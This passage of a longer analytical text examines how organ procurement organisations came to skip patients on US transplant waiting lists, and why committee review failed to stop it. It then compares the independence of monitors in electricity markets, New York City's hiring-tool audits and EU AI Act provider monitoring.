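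Some bypasses leave no such code. In a ranked open offer, the procurement organisation invites several hospitals to name a patient, and the highest-ranked of those patients gets the kidney. Yu and colleagues note that hospitals must then record a refusal for everyone above that patient, so people who never had a chance at the kidney appear to have had it declined by their doctors. In *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times investigation that appeared in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, current or former employees at 14 procurement organisations described other gaps. Many said they phoned doctors directly, which kept the details out of the central system. Others said they always entered "time constraints" as the reason, even when it was false.

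### Two readings of the wastage clause

The exception comes from a clause in the federal transplant regulation that allows "a transplant program", meaning a hospital's transplant service, to give an organ to any medically suitable candidate if the organ would otherwise go unused. The programme must report its reasons. The clause does not extend this freedom to procurement organisations.

The network nevertheless read the clause as covering these exceptions. In a September 2024 letter to HRSA, OPTN (2024) called the clause a "failsafe" against non-use and cited a National Academies report that described expedited placement as an important tool. It conceded that the practice could make allocation less equitable. It proposed a series of short trials, called rescue pathways, to test different criteria for which organs to place quickly and who should receive the offers. The first would have covered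 kidneys with poor quality scores. HRSA told the network to wait, and HRSA's *Staying Compliant* now warns that no expedited placement variance has been approved. The trials were the stronger part of the network's defence, because a comparison under fixed criteria might have shown whether leaving the list early saves organs.

In February 2025 the health department adopted the narrower reading, which HRSA (2025) repeated in a letter to the network that May. Under this reading, a hospital that has received an organ and finds that the intended patient can't use it may transplant it into someone else to avoid waste, but a procurement organisation may not make out-of-sequence offers. The wording supports the department. Still, an organisation that skipped patients in 2023 could point to years in which the network's reviewers had accepted the same justification. Calling those older cases violations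 means applying a reading that the network did not share at the time. An organisation that did the same after February 2025 could hardly claim to be uncertain about the department's position.

In April 2024, an excellent kidney went to an Illinois hospital for a multi-organ transplant. The operation fell through when the kidney had been outside the donor's body for ten hours. A kidney can last up to 48 hours on a pump. A 15-year-old in Michigan was first on the regular list for the kidney, but the Texas procurement organisation, LifeGift, made the Illinois hospital an open offer, and surgeons there transplanted it into a man 3,557 places further down the list.

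The hardest part of justified envy to prove is usually that the skipped person would have accepted the organ. In this case, the boy's surgeon had phoned both organisations to ask for the kidney and had offered to collect it himself. His calls and offer also make it hard to argue that the kidney would otherwise have gone to waste, so the narrow reading would probably not have excused the hospital either. LifeGift's chief executive told the Times that LifeGift had acted in good faith and had not meant to bypass the boy.

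### How the practice spread

Yu's team traced the growth of out-of-sequence kidney allocation. The second column below is the total of the team's three groups of out-of-sequence transplants. The last two columns cover only donors who had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence.

| Year | Kidneys transplanted out of sequence | Median place at which staff left the list | Organisations involved |
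|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 393 | 15 |
| 2021 | 789 | 66 | 46 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 46 | 56 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 27 | 55 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 28 | 56 |

Across all out-of-sequence kidneys, the median place at which staff left the list fell from 466th in 2020 to 29th in 2024, when these kidneys made up 22.6 percent of deceased-donor kidney transplants. The table also shows that staff began leaving the list at much earlier places before the practice became common. By 2021 the median for split pairs had dropped by more than 300 places, while the yearly total was still under 800. Tracking the place as well as the count could have given a monitor warning at that point.

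This was drift, because nobody with the authority to set the rules had decided that a fifth of organs should bypass the list. Two pressures behind it are fairly clear. In 2020 federal regulators moved to grade procurement organisations and replace the worst performers from 2026, so organisations recovered more organs from older or sicker donors, and these organs are harder to place. In March 2021 a change to kidney allocation widened the area in which kidneys were offered and made placement more complicated.

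Some organisations also wrote their own rules. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Mid-America Transplant in St. Louis began requiring open offers once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, then cut the limit to eight and later to six. These cuts halved the time in which patients could receive an offer in order. The organisation's head blamed the time constraints of the new national rules, although the network's contractor had found that transport distances had not changed dramatically.

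### Evidence from pairs of kidneys

Procurement organisations say they allocate organs out of sequence when hospitals keep refusing them. This claim is difficult to check with quality scores, which miss some of what surgeons consider, so Yu and colleagues used the fact that most donors have two kidneys with the same medical history. They included every donor from 2020 to 2024 with at least one kidney transplanted out of sequence, a total of 15,602 kidneys from 8,544 donors.

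The researchers classed a kidney as out of sequence if a bypass code appeared above its recipient on the list. If staff began bypassing people at place 100, a kidney accepted at place 30 was in sequence, while the same donor's other kidney, accepted at place 150, was out of sequence. Both kidneys went out of sequence for 2,745 donors, and another 1,486 donors supplied only one transplanted kidney, which was out of sequence. The other 4,313 donors had one kidney of each kind, and the researchers compared the recipients of those two kidneys.

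| | Kidney placed in sequence | Partner placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median place of recipient on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Median hours without blood supply, on ice or a pump | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Recipients who had not yet needed dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White recipients | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian recipients | 6.5% | 10.9% |
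| Male recipients | 56.9% | 66.1% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |

The comparison largely rules out explanations based on the donor as a whole, such as age or illness, since a hospital had typically accepted the donor's other kidney for someone in the top ten. The extra freedom to choose recipients did not produce measurably better results, as patients and transplanted kidneys survived about equally well in both groups.

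A defect in one of a donor's two kidneys remains possible. The national data do not record injuries or unusual anatomy on one side, and 57.7 percent of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, more than chance would explain, which suggests that the side mattered. A hospital may also accept one kidney from a doubtful donor but hesitate to take two. That might explain why only 14 percent of the second kidneys went to the hospital that had accepted the first, a pattern that Yu's team found odd for a practice meant to save time. The longer times are also ambiguous, because a delay can be a reason for departing from the list order as well as a result of it.

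Split pairs account for only 38 percent of the out-of-sequence kidneys. In 2024, pairs in which both kidneys were allocated out of sequence had a median quality score of 64, compared with 55 for split pairs. A higher score means a shorter expected life for the kidney, so the argument for expedited placement is stronger for pairs in which both were allocated out of sequence. The paired comparison does little to test that argument.

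### Who moved up

The recipients had spent less time on dialysis partly because kidney candidates rank mainly by waiting time, so almost any group from around place 462 will have waited less than one from around place 9. The differences in insurance and race are harder to dismiss, but they may also partly reflect who registers early in their illness and therefore sits lower on the list. A better comparison would set each recipient against the skipped candidates whose doctors would have accepted that kidney, but the records don't show which doctors would have done so.

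The Times found a similar imbalance across all organs. White people made up 39 percent of the waiting list but received 46 percent of transplants in 2024, and 50 percent when staff skipped patients. About 80 percent of donated hearts in recent years went to people sick enough to be in hospital, but fewer than 40 percent did when staff skipped patients. The newspaper also counted more than 1,200 people who died over five years after staff had skipped them near the top of a list, though some of their doctors might have refused the organ.

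Individual hospitals can differ from the national pattern. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 kidney recipients at the University of Wisconsin, 89 of whom received out-of-sequence kidneys. Those 89 were older and had waited 996 days on average, against 1,399 for the others, but the researchers found no difference by race or sex. With only 89 people in this group, they could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points. The hospital's data also contained no standard record of why each kidney was allocated out of sequence, so even the transplant team could not tell which exceptions were justified.

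### Differences between organisations and claims of favouritism

The Times found that by 2024 virtually every procurement organisation was skipping patients in at least 10 percent of its allocations, and a few were doing so in more than 30 percent. This variation is worth investigating because it could reflect habit or preference, as well as organs that are harder to place or more cautious local hospitals.

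Lifebanc, in northeast Ohio, had the highest rate over two years, allocating more than a third of its kidneys, livers, hearts and lungs out of sequence. The Cleveland Clinic received more of those organs than all other hospitals combined. Ten current or former employees said Lifebanc used open offers to steer organs to the clinic. They said this began after Lifebanc hired leaders from the clinic and signed a contract to pay it for medical advisers. Lifebanc replied that every procurement organisation makes such offers to hospitals it thinks likely to accept. Another hospital nearby accepted organs at a higher rate, and Lifebanc said it made out-of-sequence offers to that hospital too. The Cleveland Clinic said it did not control allocation.

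In South Carolina, three former employees described a spreadsheet of preferred doctors to call when staff were too busy to work through the list. The organisation's chief executive said staff used it only for organs at risk of going to waste. At least 16 hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients to call when an open offer came. One hospital, UVA Health, said its list contained people who had agreed to take lower-quality organs.

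The concentration of Lifebanc's organs at one hospital can be measured, but the motive is an allegation that Lifebanc disputes. A monitor can act without settling the motive, because on the department's reading an open offer by a procurement organisation breaks the rule whichever hospital receives it. The motive does affect the remedy, since staff who misread a clause need training, but if they were favouring a hospital, the regulator would have to examine contracts and hiring.

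### Why recorded bypasses led to little action

Each month, analysts at the network's contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), received a list of possible out-of-sequence allocations and wrote to procurement organisations for their reasons. A random half of each organisation's cases then went to the network's membership and standards committee, which reviewed each organisation about once a year. Under that timetable, an out-of-sequence allocation in March 2024 would reach the committee in July 2025.

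Little came of a 2024 complaint about five allocations. Three were by the same organisation, which cited the donor's age, biopsy results and long hours on ice. The committee never looked at those three because they weren't in the random half selected for review. It reviewed 40 others from that organisation and closed the review without action. According to OPTN, the committee had decided that the organisation took every necessary step to avoid non-use. The complaint never reached the committee's leaders.

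More than 99.5 percent of reviewed cases ended without action, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and in five years the committee never went beyond its mildest sanction, a notice of noncompliance. This was likely because reviewers asked whether an organ had been at risk, and there was nearly always some reason to think so. Nobody could observe whether the 50th or 100th person on the list would have accepted it. Reviewers also can't tell from reading files one at a time that staff now stop following the list at place 28, when they used to stop at 393.

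But the committee also had the totals. It saw a presentation on the increase in February 2022 and later formed a subcommittee, which met six times before pausing to wait for a definition of late refusals and for the work on rescue pathways. There was no set level of skipping at which somebody had to act. A former member also complained that the committee consisted largely of transplant doctors and procurement officials policing themselves. The network's president replied that its members were volunteers who did their best and found motives hard to determine.

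HRSA acknowledges in its *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* that the monthly case review did not lead to meaningful action on noncompliance. HRSA shares some responsibility. Its representatives were ex officio members of the committee, and meeting notes obtained by the Times show that federal regulators had known of the increase since 2022. The newspaper found that they did little until early 2025.

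### A common definition and monthly reports

In May 2025 HRSA told the committee to judge each organisation on its overall pattern and to give trends priority over single cases. This required a shared definition of an out-of-sequence allocation, which is now one that departs from the match run and is inconsistent with network policy. Analysts identify these allocations by the five bypass codes. The codes only approximate the definition, so the count will miss bypasses that were not coded and may include some that policy permits.

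The public dashboard launched in August 2025 and the monthly reports on all 55 procurement organisations use this count. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* shows the format with an invented organisation, OPO-X. Organisations have 30 days to report what happened to their offers, so the results run a month behind the data. A report produced in mid-January 2026 covered results up to November 2025.

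The graphs show the raw monthly rate and a weighted average that favours recent months. In its standard form, the average is

$$A(t) = 0.2\,x(t) + 0.8\,A(t-1)$$

where $x(t)$ is the rate in month $t$. If an organisation's rate jumps from 10 to 20 percent and stays there, the average reaches 12 percent after one month, 14.9 after three and 17.4 after six. In exchange for this slowness, it cuts random monthly variation to about a third. Unlike the cumulative sum test, it comes with no limit that triggers an alarm.

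The reports also compare each hospital's share of an organisation's out-of-sequence organs with its share of all the organisation's organs. OPO-X's most favoured hospital received 6.4 percent of the out-of-sequence organs and 2.7 percent of all organs. A pattern like the one alleged at Lifebanc would stand out in this comparison, but HRSA keeps the real reports private because small numbers could identify patients.

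### What comparison with a median misses

Each report sets the organisation's rate beside the national median. Suppose five organisations skip patients in 5, 8, 10, 15 and 30 percent of allocations, and then all five double their rates. The median doubles from 10 to 20 percent. The organisation that went from 15 to 30 percent still ranks second and is still at 1.5 times the median. For any common factor $c$,

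$$\frac{c\,r_i}{c\,m} = \frac{r_i}{m}$$

where $r_i$ is one organisation's rate and $m$ is the median. Comparison with the median therefore finds organisations that differ from their peers and misses a rise that they all share, which is what happened between 2020 and 2024.

OPO-X skipped patients in 18.2 percent of allocations, about eight times the national rate in 2018. This looks ordinary next to the current median of 15.5 percent, and OPO-X ranked only 21st of 55. The graphs plot the median, but a reader who sees only the latest 12 months will mistake the raised level for normal. A fixed baseline from before the increase would solve this, as it does for other kinds of drift.

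### What followed

The share of kidneys transplanted out of sequence fell from 20.2 percent in the year to October 2024 to 16.8 percent in the year to October 2025, according to He and colleagues. The kidney score runs from 0 for the best expected function to 100 for the worst.

| Kidney score | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| 21–34 | 13.5% | 9.5% |
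| 35–85 | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| 86–100 | 29.6% | 30.7% |
| All | 20.2% | 16.8% |

Skipping declined except among the worst-scoring kidneys, where the case for quick placement is strongest. The network changed the score at the end of October 2024, removing the donor's race and hepatitis C status, so the rows cover different kinds of kidneys in the two years. The dashboard can't explain most of the fall, since it existed for only the last few months and HRSA had already seen signs of improvement by May 2025. Some of the decline could also come from a change in recording, if staff moved to ranked open offers that leave no bypass code.

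The two teams counted almost the same number of out-of-sequence kidneys before the change, 4,595 and 4,589, but divided by different totals, so Yu's 22.6 percent is the wrong baseline for measuring the fall.

In He's data, the share of recovered kidneys that went unused also fell, from 30.3 percent in the first year to 28.0 percent in the second. HRSA has long argued that skipping patients does not prevent waste, because non-use rose as skipping rose and tends to be higher at organisations that skip more. The latest figures count against the fear that following the list would waste many more kidneys. They also fit HRSA's argument but don't prove it, because an organisation with many difficult organs would probably have high rates of both skipping and non-use, and organisations that recover fewer doubtful kidneys will waste fewer whatever order they follow.

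Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reported that the number of deceased kidney donors fell from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025, the first decline in more than a decade. Total kidney transplants fell by only 116, or 0.4 percent, because hospitals used more of the kidneys and living donations rose, according to the Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026).

The collaborative, which campaigns for more living donation, suggests three causes: public alarm at reports of attempts to recover organs from patients who showed signs of life, withdrawals from donor registries, and greater caution among procurement organisations under investigation. It infers these from the timing of events. The first two concern donor safety, not the skipping of patients on a list. The Independent's *Public mistrust linked to drop in deceased donor organ donations* notes that heart, liver and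 lung transplants still increased, so mistrust alone is an incomplete explanation.

The pressures that encouraged open offers remain. About 1 in 5 donated organs still go unused, according to KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant* (2026), and procurement organisations object to grades that depend on surgeons' decisions to accept organs. The American Society of Nephrology points out that hospitals have the opposite incentive, because a small drop in their success rates can threaten their standing. Crowell & Moring reports that the federal rule of November 2026 keeps the grades and should open 35 service areas to competition.

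A written fast track could replace the open-ended exception with a rule whose results a monitor can recompute. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) lists a draft protocol for hard-to-place kidneys that was under review that January. Its effect will depend on how "hard to place" is defined. A common definition requires refusals down to the 100th place on the list, but in 2024 staff had left the list before the 89th place for about three-quarters of out-of-sequence kidneys. Agreement on a definition may be slow. The November rule dropped a proposed definition of a "medically complex organ" because the field had not agreed on what complexity means.

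## What makes a monitor independent

The committee that reviewed cases of skipped transplant patients had the records it needed, but most of its members came from the organisations under review. A monitor's independence from the organisations it reviews is easier to judge part by part, because an outsider can look up each part in a contract, a budget or a rulebook.

| Part | What to look up | How a housing office could abuse it |
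|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Who signs the monitor's contract and who can end it | Replace a monitor that finds too much |
| Pay | Who approves the budget, and whether payment can stop during a dispute | Cut the budget after a critical report |
| Reporting line | Who supervises the monitor and receives its findings | Put the monitor under the lettings manager |
| Data | Whether the monitor can draw records without asking | Hand over selected files, or hand them over late |
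| Code | Who wrote the program that recomputes the allocation | Supply its own program, faults included |
| Publication | Who can change or delay a report | Soften the conclusion |
| Remit | Who decides what the monitor may examine | Rule an embarrassing subject out of bounds |

Access to data and code determines what a monitor can find. The other parts of its independence affect whether it can afford to investigate and whether anyone hears about the results.

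### Data and code

A monitor that uses the operator's data inherits any errors in the data. California's grid operator has an internal monitor that checks how the operator caps power plants' offers. According to an audit by FERC (2018), the monitor reviews whether plant owners' data look reasonable, then replicates the operator's method using the data stored in the operator's system. The audit also found that the operator lacked sufficient controls to ensure that certain data from market participants were accurate. If an owner claims a fuel cost of $60 per megawatt-hour when the true cost is $40, and $60 looks plausible, the operator and the monitor will calculate the same inflated cap.

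The operator had also not tested generators as often as its tariff required. These generators received payment for ancillary services, which help keep the grid stable, so a monitor could have confirmed every payment without learning whether the plants could provide the service. Only a physical test, or tracing a sample of inputs to invoices and meters, would have given the monitor new information.

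A monitor that writes its own code avoids copying the operator's bugs, but two programs can still fail together if some cases are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a competent programmer, working alone from the written rules, gets case $x$ wrong. Two programmers who never speak to each other will both get it wrong with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all cases, this gives

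$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the product of the two average error rates. The second is positive whenever cases differ in difficulty, so the joint failure rate is higher than that product.

Suppose that 60 of the housing office's 1,200 yearly lettings depend on an awkward clause about children who live half the week with each parent. Each programmer has a 40 percent chance of misreading the clause and makes no other mistakes. There is a 16 percent chance that both misread it, so both programs will be wrong in an average of 9.6 lettings a year. That is 20 times the estimate from squaring the average error rate of 2 percent, which gives about one letting every two years. In any given year, both programs will be wrong on all 60 lettings or on none. If both programmers misread the clause in the same way, the programs'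 results will match for all 60 and the monitor will see no residuals.

Agreement between two programs is therefore good evidence that both are correct in ordinary cases, but much weaker evidence in cases that depend on an ambiguous clause. A third program would lower the chance of a shared misreading to 6.4 percent, but asking the council what the clause means would be cheaper. The monitor should also work from the rules rather than the operator's staff manual, which will contain the operator's misreadings. A few of the hard cases are worth working out by hand even when the programs agree.

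None of this makes a second program less useful against plain departures from the text, such as MISO's software error.

### The dispute at PJM

Until 2008, PJM's monitor was a department inside PJM. Its head, Joseph Bowring, told a FERC conference in April 2007 that management regarded him as "first an employee of PJM with all the duties of an employee", which included obeying orders. He did not think this was compatible with independent monitoring. Within three weeks, a group of consumer advocates and electricity buyers filed a complaint with FERC, and so did an organisation of state regulators. Both accused PJM of violating its tariff, which obliged PJM's president to give the monitor adequate resources, access to information and cooperation.

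FERC's *Order on Offer of Settlement and Complaints* (2007) examined each allegation, using more than 2,700 pages of documents from Bowring and PJM. The most important allegations were these.

| Bowring's allegation | PJM's answer and the records | FERC's finding |
|---|---|---|
| PJM targeted two of his staff for transfer to its Markets Department | They took jobs that suited their expertise, and one told a personnel officer that there had been no intimidation | Staffing was still adequate |
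| PJM planned to put the head of that department in charge of the monitor's database | PJM had not adopted the plan, which concerned only users' permissions | No violation unless PJM limited the monitor's access or let others alter its data |
| The chief operating officer ordered him to remove a section of his annual report for 2005 | Her e-mail suggested that he go over the analysis with two senior employees who had concerns | The analysis stayed in the report |
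| PJM stopped him from analysing an auction for New Jersey's regulator | PJM had the right to limit the monitor's work for states | The tariff did not entitle him to take on such requests |

The annual report is the most revealing case. Bowring had concluded that one of PJM's markets lacked structural competition, meaning that it had too few competing sellers. The published version kept his analysis but replaced the conclusion with a promise to make a recommendation later. FERC found it unclear whether PJM had wanted to change the conclusion or only to check revised work that had skipped internal review. Both explanations are plausible, and Bowring had not insisted on his wording. But readers could not tell that the monitor had reached a firmer view than the published one.

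FERC found that PJM had not violated its tariff. It noted that Bowring had declined to allege a violation and had said only that PJM's actions might escalate into one. The state regulators objected that FERC had given his opinion too much weight. They had a point, since he still worked for the managers he was describing. However, he had called one of PJM's actions a violation in a January 2007 e-mail to FERC's staff.

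The finding of no violation is weaker evidence of Bowring's independence than it seems, because the tariff guaranteed him little independence. It made him responsible to both the president and the board, and it gave him no right to publish without review. FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement and Denying Rehearing* (2008) cites the tariff's lack of detail as a reason for finding no violation. FERC also refused to hold the hearing the complainants wanted, reasoning that the documents were sufficient and that a settlement had by then provided the remedies they sought. RTO Insider's *Lessons Unlearned* reports that state regulators thought the inquiry fell short.

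FERC concluded that, even without a violation, the tension between Bowring and management could compromise his work. It found preliminarily that he should report only to PJM's board or an independent board committee, and told the parties to negotiate the rest. PJM had already offered to create an external monitor and to keep Bowring for two years. The settlement gave Monitoring Analytics, a new company Bowring had formed, a six-year term as monitor from June 2008.

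Several settlement terms correspond closely to the allegations. Nobody may preview, screen, alter, delete or delay the monitor's findings, and PJM's management receives the annual report at the same time as FERC and the states. The monitor may carry out studies when a committee of state regulators requests them in writing. It also has direct access to PJM's data and controls its own information technology, according to PJM's announcement, which ElectricNet published as *Settlement Resolves Future Structure, Independence Of PJM Market Monitoring Unit* (2008).

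Other terms protect the company's income and position. PJM collects the monitor's budget, initially $9,276,712 a year, from its customers through a separate charge, and FERC settles disputes over the amount. PJM's board can propose to end the contract, but the contract can't end until FERC has found the termination justified and approved a process for choosing a successor, and the successor has been selected. For the first six years, anyone who wanted to change these rules without the other parties' agreement had to meet a stricter legal test than usual.

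The board still reviews the budget and can propose a replacement, so the separation is incomplete. The monitor also gained no power to give PJM orders. The biggest change is that PJM would now have to justify dismissing the monitor before an outside body. The monitor had also faced pressure from outside PJM's management. In 2025 FERC's chairman recalled that during his 17 years as a state regulator in PJM's area, special interests had wanted the monitor muzzled or fired.

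### Internal monitors at the Southwest Power Pool and in California

In Order 719, issued in 2008, FERC required grid operators to give their monitors access to market data and to have them report to the operator's board instead of its management. But it let each operator choose between an internal monitor, an external one and a mixture, so other operators did not have to follow PJM's example. RTO Insider's *Order 719* attributes later problems at the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), another grid operator, partly to compromises in that order.

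SPP's in-house monitor reported to an Oversight Committee of the board, but the executives it was supposed to be independent of still had influence over it. FERC's auditors reported in July 2016 that SPP executives had attended the monitor's meetings with the committee, which gave them inappropriate access to information about the monitor's operations. According to Utility Dive, the executives had also helped evaluate the monitor's director, approve the unit's budget and adjust its staff's pay.

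Substantive disagreements made this arrangement more worrying. In May 2016, SPP's chief executive described a dispute over what to pay gas plants that SPP orders to run. The owner of such a plant may be able to charge almost any price because the grid needs the plant at that moment. The monitor objected to letting owners name their own costs, and SPP had been unable to get the two sides to agree.

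SPP emphasised that the auditors had found no instance of it exerting inappropriate influence on the monitor and had not recommended an external monitor. This is a fair reply to any claim that executives had dictated results, but it is weaker evidence of independence. An employee who knows who sets the bonuses may avoid a subject without being asked, and an auditor would find no trace of that.

There are also reasons to doubt that the inquiry was thorough. Two former SPP monitors said the operator fired them for voicing concerns about the unit's autonomy, according to RTO Insider's *PA15-6*. RTO Insider also reported that FERC had effectively ended its 13-month inquiry without interviewing Joshua W. Martin III of the Oversight Committee, whom it described as a key witness. The monitors' account remains an allegation, but the committee's members were among the people best placed to test it.

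FERC had examined SPP's internal divisions before. Its *Order Approving Audit Report, Determining Issue of Separation of Functions* (2009) required corrective action after an audit of a different part of the organisation, the Regional Entity, which dealt with reliability standards.

The 2016 report prompted California's grid operator to begin planning similar reforms before FERC's auditors arrived. The auditors still found that executives were too closely involved in the monitor's budget, staffing and pay, and in the director's performance review. The director had reported administratively to the chief executive until March 2017, when a new committee of two board members took over. FERC told the operator to let this committee approve the monitor's budget, subject only to the board's approval of the budget as a whole.

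The auditors also looked at less obvious forms of dependence. The operator had moved some of its staff, including people whose work the monitor oversees, closer to the monitor's desks, which put confidential inquiries at risk. And when the operator proposed new market rules to FERC, it had included the monitor's comments in its own filing, so FERC could not easily tell what the monitor thought if the two disagreed. The monitor began filing separately in February 2017, and the auditors recommended that it use its own lawyers when necessary.

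### MISO's attempt to narrow the remit

Reporting to the board protects a monitor from managers, but it doesn't help much when the board itself objects. MISO's monitor, Potomac Economics, had criticised the assumptions behind a plan for 24 transmission projects costing an estimated $21.8 billion, including how MISO compared their benefits with their costs. MISO's board approved the plan in December 2024. In February 2025, a board committee told Potomac Economics that MISO would not pay for further work on transmission planning until the matter was resolved, according to S&P Global's *Responses vary on MISO's petition on watchdog role in transmission planning* (2025).

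The committee also told MISO to ask FERC whether the monitor should have any role in transmission planning. MISO filed its petition in May, arguing that its tariff gave the monitor no such role. Utility Dive reported that transmission owners such as Ameren, Duke Energy and Entergy agreed, and told FERC that customers should not have to pay for unsolicited work. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, which campaigns for more transmission, warned that the monitor's remit might otherwise keep growing.

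These arguments deserve some weight. A monitor that can choose any subject and bill customers for the work has a financial reason to expand it, and transmission planning involves engineering and state policy as well as markets. The Organization of MISO States, which represents state regulators, suggested a compromise in which the monitor would comment on how plans affect markets but take no part in the decisions.

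Opponents of MISO's petition argued that new power lines change prices. Mississippi's regulator said the monitor should be free to point out unreasonable assumptions that could lead to overinvestment. A coalition of large customers suspected that MISO would never have filed the petition if the monitor had praised the plan. That is hard to prove, but the timing supports it, since MISO had stopped paying for the monitor's work on the plan while the criticism was still unresolved.

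FERC rejected the petition in July 2025. According to Utility Dive, it held that the tariff "unambiguously" allows the monitor to review actions that affect the competitiveness and efficiency of MISO's markets, and that transmission planning is one of them. RTO Insider's *EL25-80* described the ruling as a victory for the monitor in a dispute over compensation. One FERC commissioner stressed in a separate opinion that the ruling did not create an independent transmission monitor. On this view, Potomac Economics may analyse how a plan affects the market but does not supervise the planners.

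The monitor won because the tariff's wording was broad and an outside body could interpret it. Even so, for about five months the monitor didn't know whether it would be paid for this part of its work. A smaller company might have dropped the subject. A rule that payment continues until the regulator decides would remove most of the pressure to do so, and if the operator won, it could recover the money from a later budget.

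A monitor also needs distance from the operator's opponents. Later in July, regulators from five states asked FERC to find that MISO had miscalculated the plan's benefits, and Potomac Economics (2025) asked to join the case. A new group that says it represents electricity customers then raised questions about the monitor's contacts with those states, according to RTO Insider's *EL25-109*. Contact alone doesn't show that the monitor acted improperly, because state regulators are among the people it serves. But a monitor can answer such questions more easily if it publishes its analysis to everyone at once and keeps a record of whom it has advised.

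### Hiring tools in New York and high-risk AI in Europe

Grid monitors have a regulator behind them and customers who pay for them. Two laws on automated decisions use much lighter arrangements.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, whereas Meta's reviewer checks the gap between audiences against agreed limits.

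The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. That rules out the most direct conflicts. But the employer or vendor still selects the auditor, pays the fee and provides much of the data, so an auditor with a reputation for severity may lose business. (A later section covers experiments on who pays auditors.)

Another weakness is that the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers are the first to judge whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

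The European Union's AI Act relies on self-monitoring. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must plan and run monitoring after sale, collecting and analysing performance data over the system's lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. The provider must also report serious incidents to national authorities. The monitoring duty has not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as software that decides who is admitted to a school, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

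There are good reasons for providers to monitor the systems they supply. A company that supplies admissions software to 50 school authorities can spot a fault that would look like bad luck at any one of them, and it knows the code well enough to fix it. It is also separate from the school authorities that operate the system. However, it is judging its own product and could lose customers by reporting a fault. Providers' monitoring is therefore useful as evidence for someone else, such as the national authorities, who can demand documents and, under stricter conditions, source code.

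### The cases compared

In the table below, "yes" means that the rules protect the monitor on that point from the organisation whose system it checks. "Untested" means that the outcome of the dispute did not depend on that point.

| Part | PJM before 2008 | PJM after the settlement | SPP at the 2016 audit | MISO in 2025 | New York's auditors | AI Act providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | No | Yes | No | Untested | No | No |
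| Pay | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Reporting line | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Data | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Code | Partly | Yes | Untested | Partly | Partly | No |
| Publication | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Remit | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. SPP gets "partly" for publication because FERC allowed it in 2006 to comment on its monitor's drafts as long as it did not force changes. MISO gets "partly" for code because its monitor ran its own market simulation but did not recalculate the reserve requirement. New York's auditors can calculate the ratios themselves, but from results the tool produced.

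Adding up the entries would be misleading, because one gap can make the other protections worthless. A monitor with a secure contract can't recompute anything without data. Even with perfect data, it may find a violation that the public never hears about if its reports go through the operator's management.

The table also measures how well a monitor's independence is protected, not how well the monitor detects problems. Potomac Economics did well on most parts of it and still missed MISO's software error. Nobody in these disputes compared how many violations internal and external monitors found.

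### What distance costs

An operator may object that an outsider will understand the system less well and get less help from the staff. An outsider will take longer to learn why a clerk recorded something oddly, and staff who see the monitor as an opponent will answer only the questions they are asked. A monitor whose work nobody reviews can also publish mistakes. PJM's managers said they had concerns about Bowring's analysis, and some of those concerns may have been justified.

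PJM's settlement moved the monitor out of the company's chain of command and preserved its knowledge of the markets by keeping the same people. Bowring continued to run the monitoring, and the settlement arranged for PJM employees to move to his company. It also gave the monitor regular meetings with the board and a liaison inside PJM, and a separate agreement specified how PJM would supply data. This is harder to copy where no experienced internal monitor exists.

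A monitor can attend the operator's meetings and hear its reasons without letting the operator decide the monitor's budget. In California, the monitor's director routinely attended the executives' monthly meetings until spring 2018, when he began going only when invited and giving his views to the board separately. He thought this was more effective and better for independence, partly because the executives could talk more openly about matters that didn't concern him. FERC's auditors meanwhile encouraged the monitor to keep advising internal committees on issues with a large effect on the market.

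An operator that sees a report before publication can correct factual errors, but it can also delay the report or lobby for softer language. PJM's settlement bans previews. FERC's earlier position on SPP let the operator comment but not compel changes, which would catch more mistakes. A monitor could catch most errors and still limit the operator's influence by sending it only the monitor's data and calculations, not its conclusions, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks. The monitor would then publish the operator's reply alongside the report.

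A strong working relationship between operator and monitor still matters. The commissioner who stressed the limits of the MISO ruling also called it essential, and was disappointed that the two had not settled the matter themselves. But cooperation that depends on goodwill is most likely to fail when the monitor has found something serious. A monitor with the right to draw data directly needs the operator's help only to interpret it.

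Bowring and David Patton, the president of Potomac Economics, often disagree, but both insist that monitors must be independent, according to RTO Insider. Both run companies that sell external monitoring, so they have a financial interest in that position.

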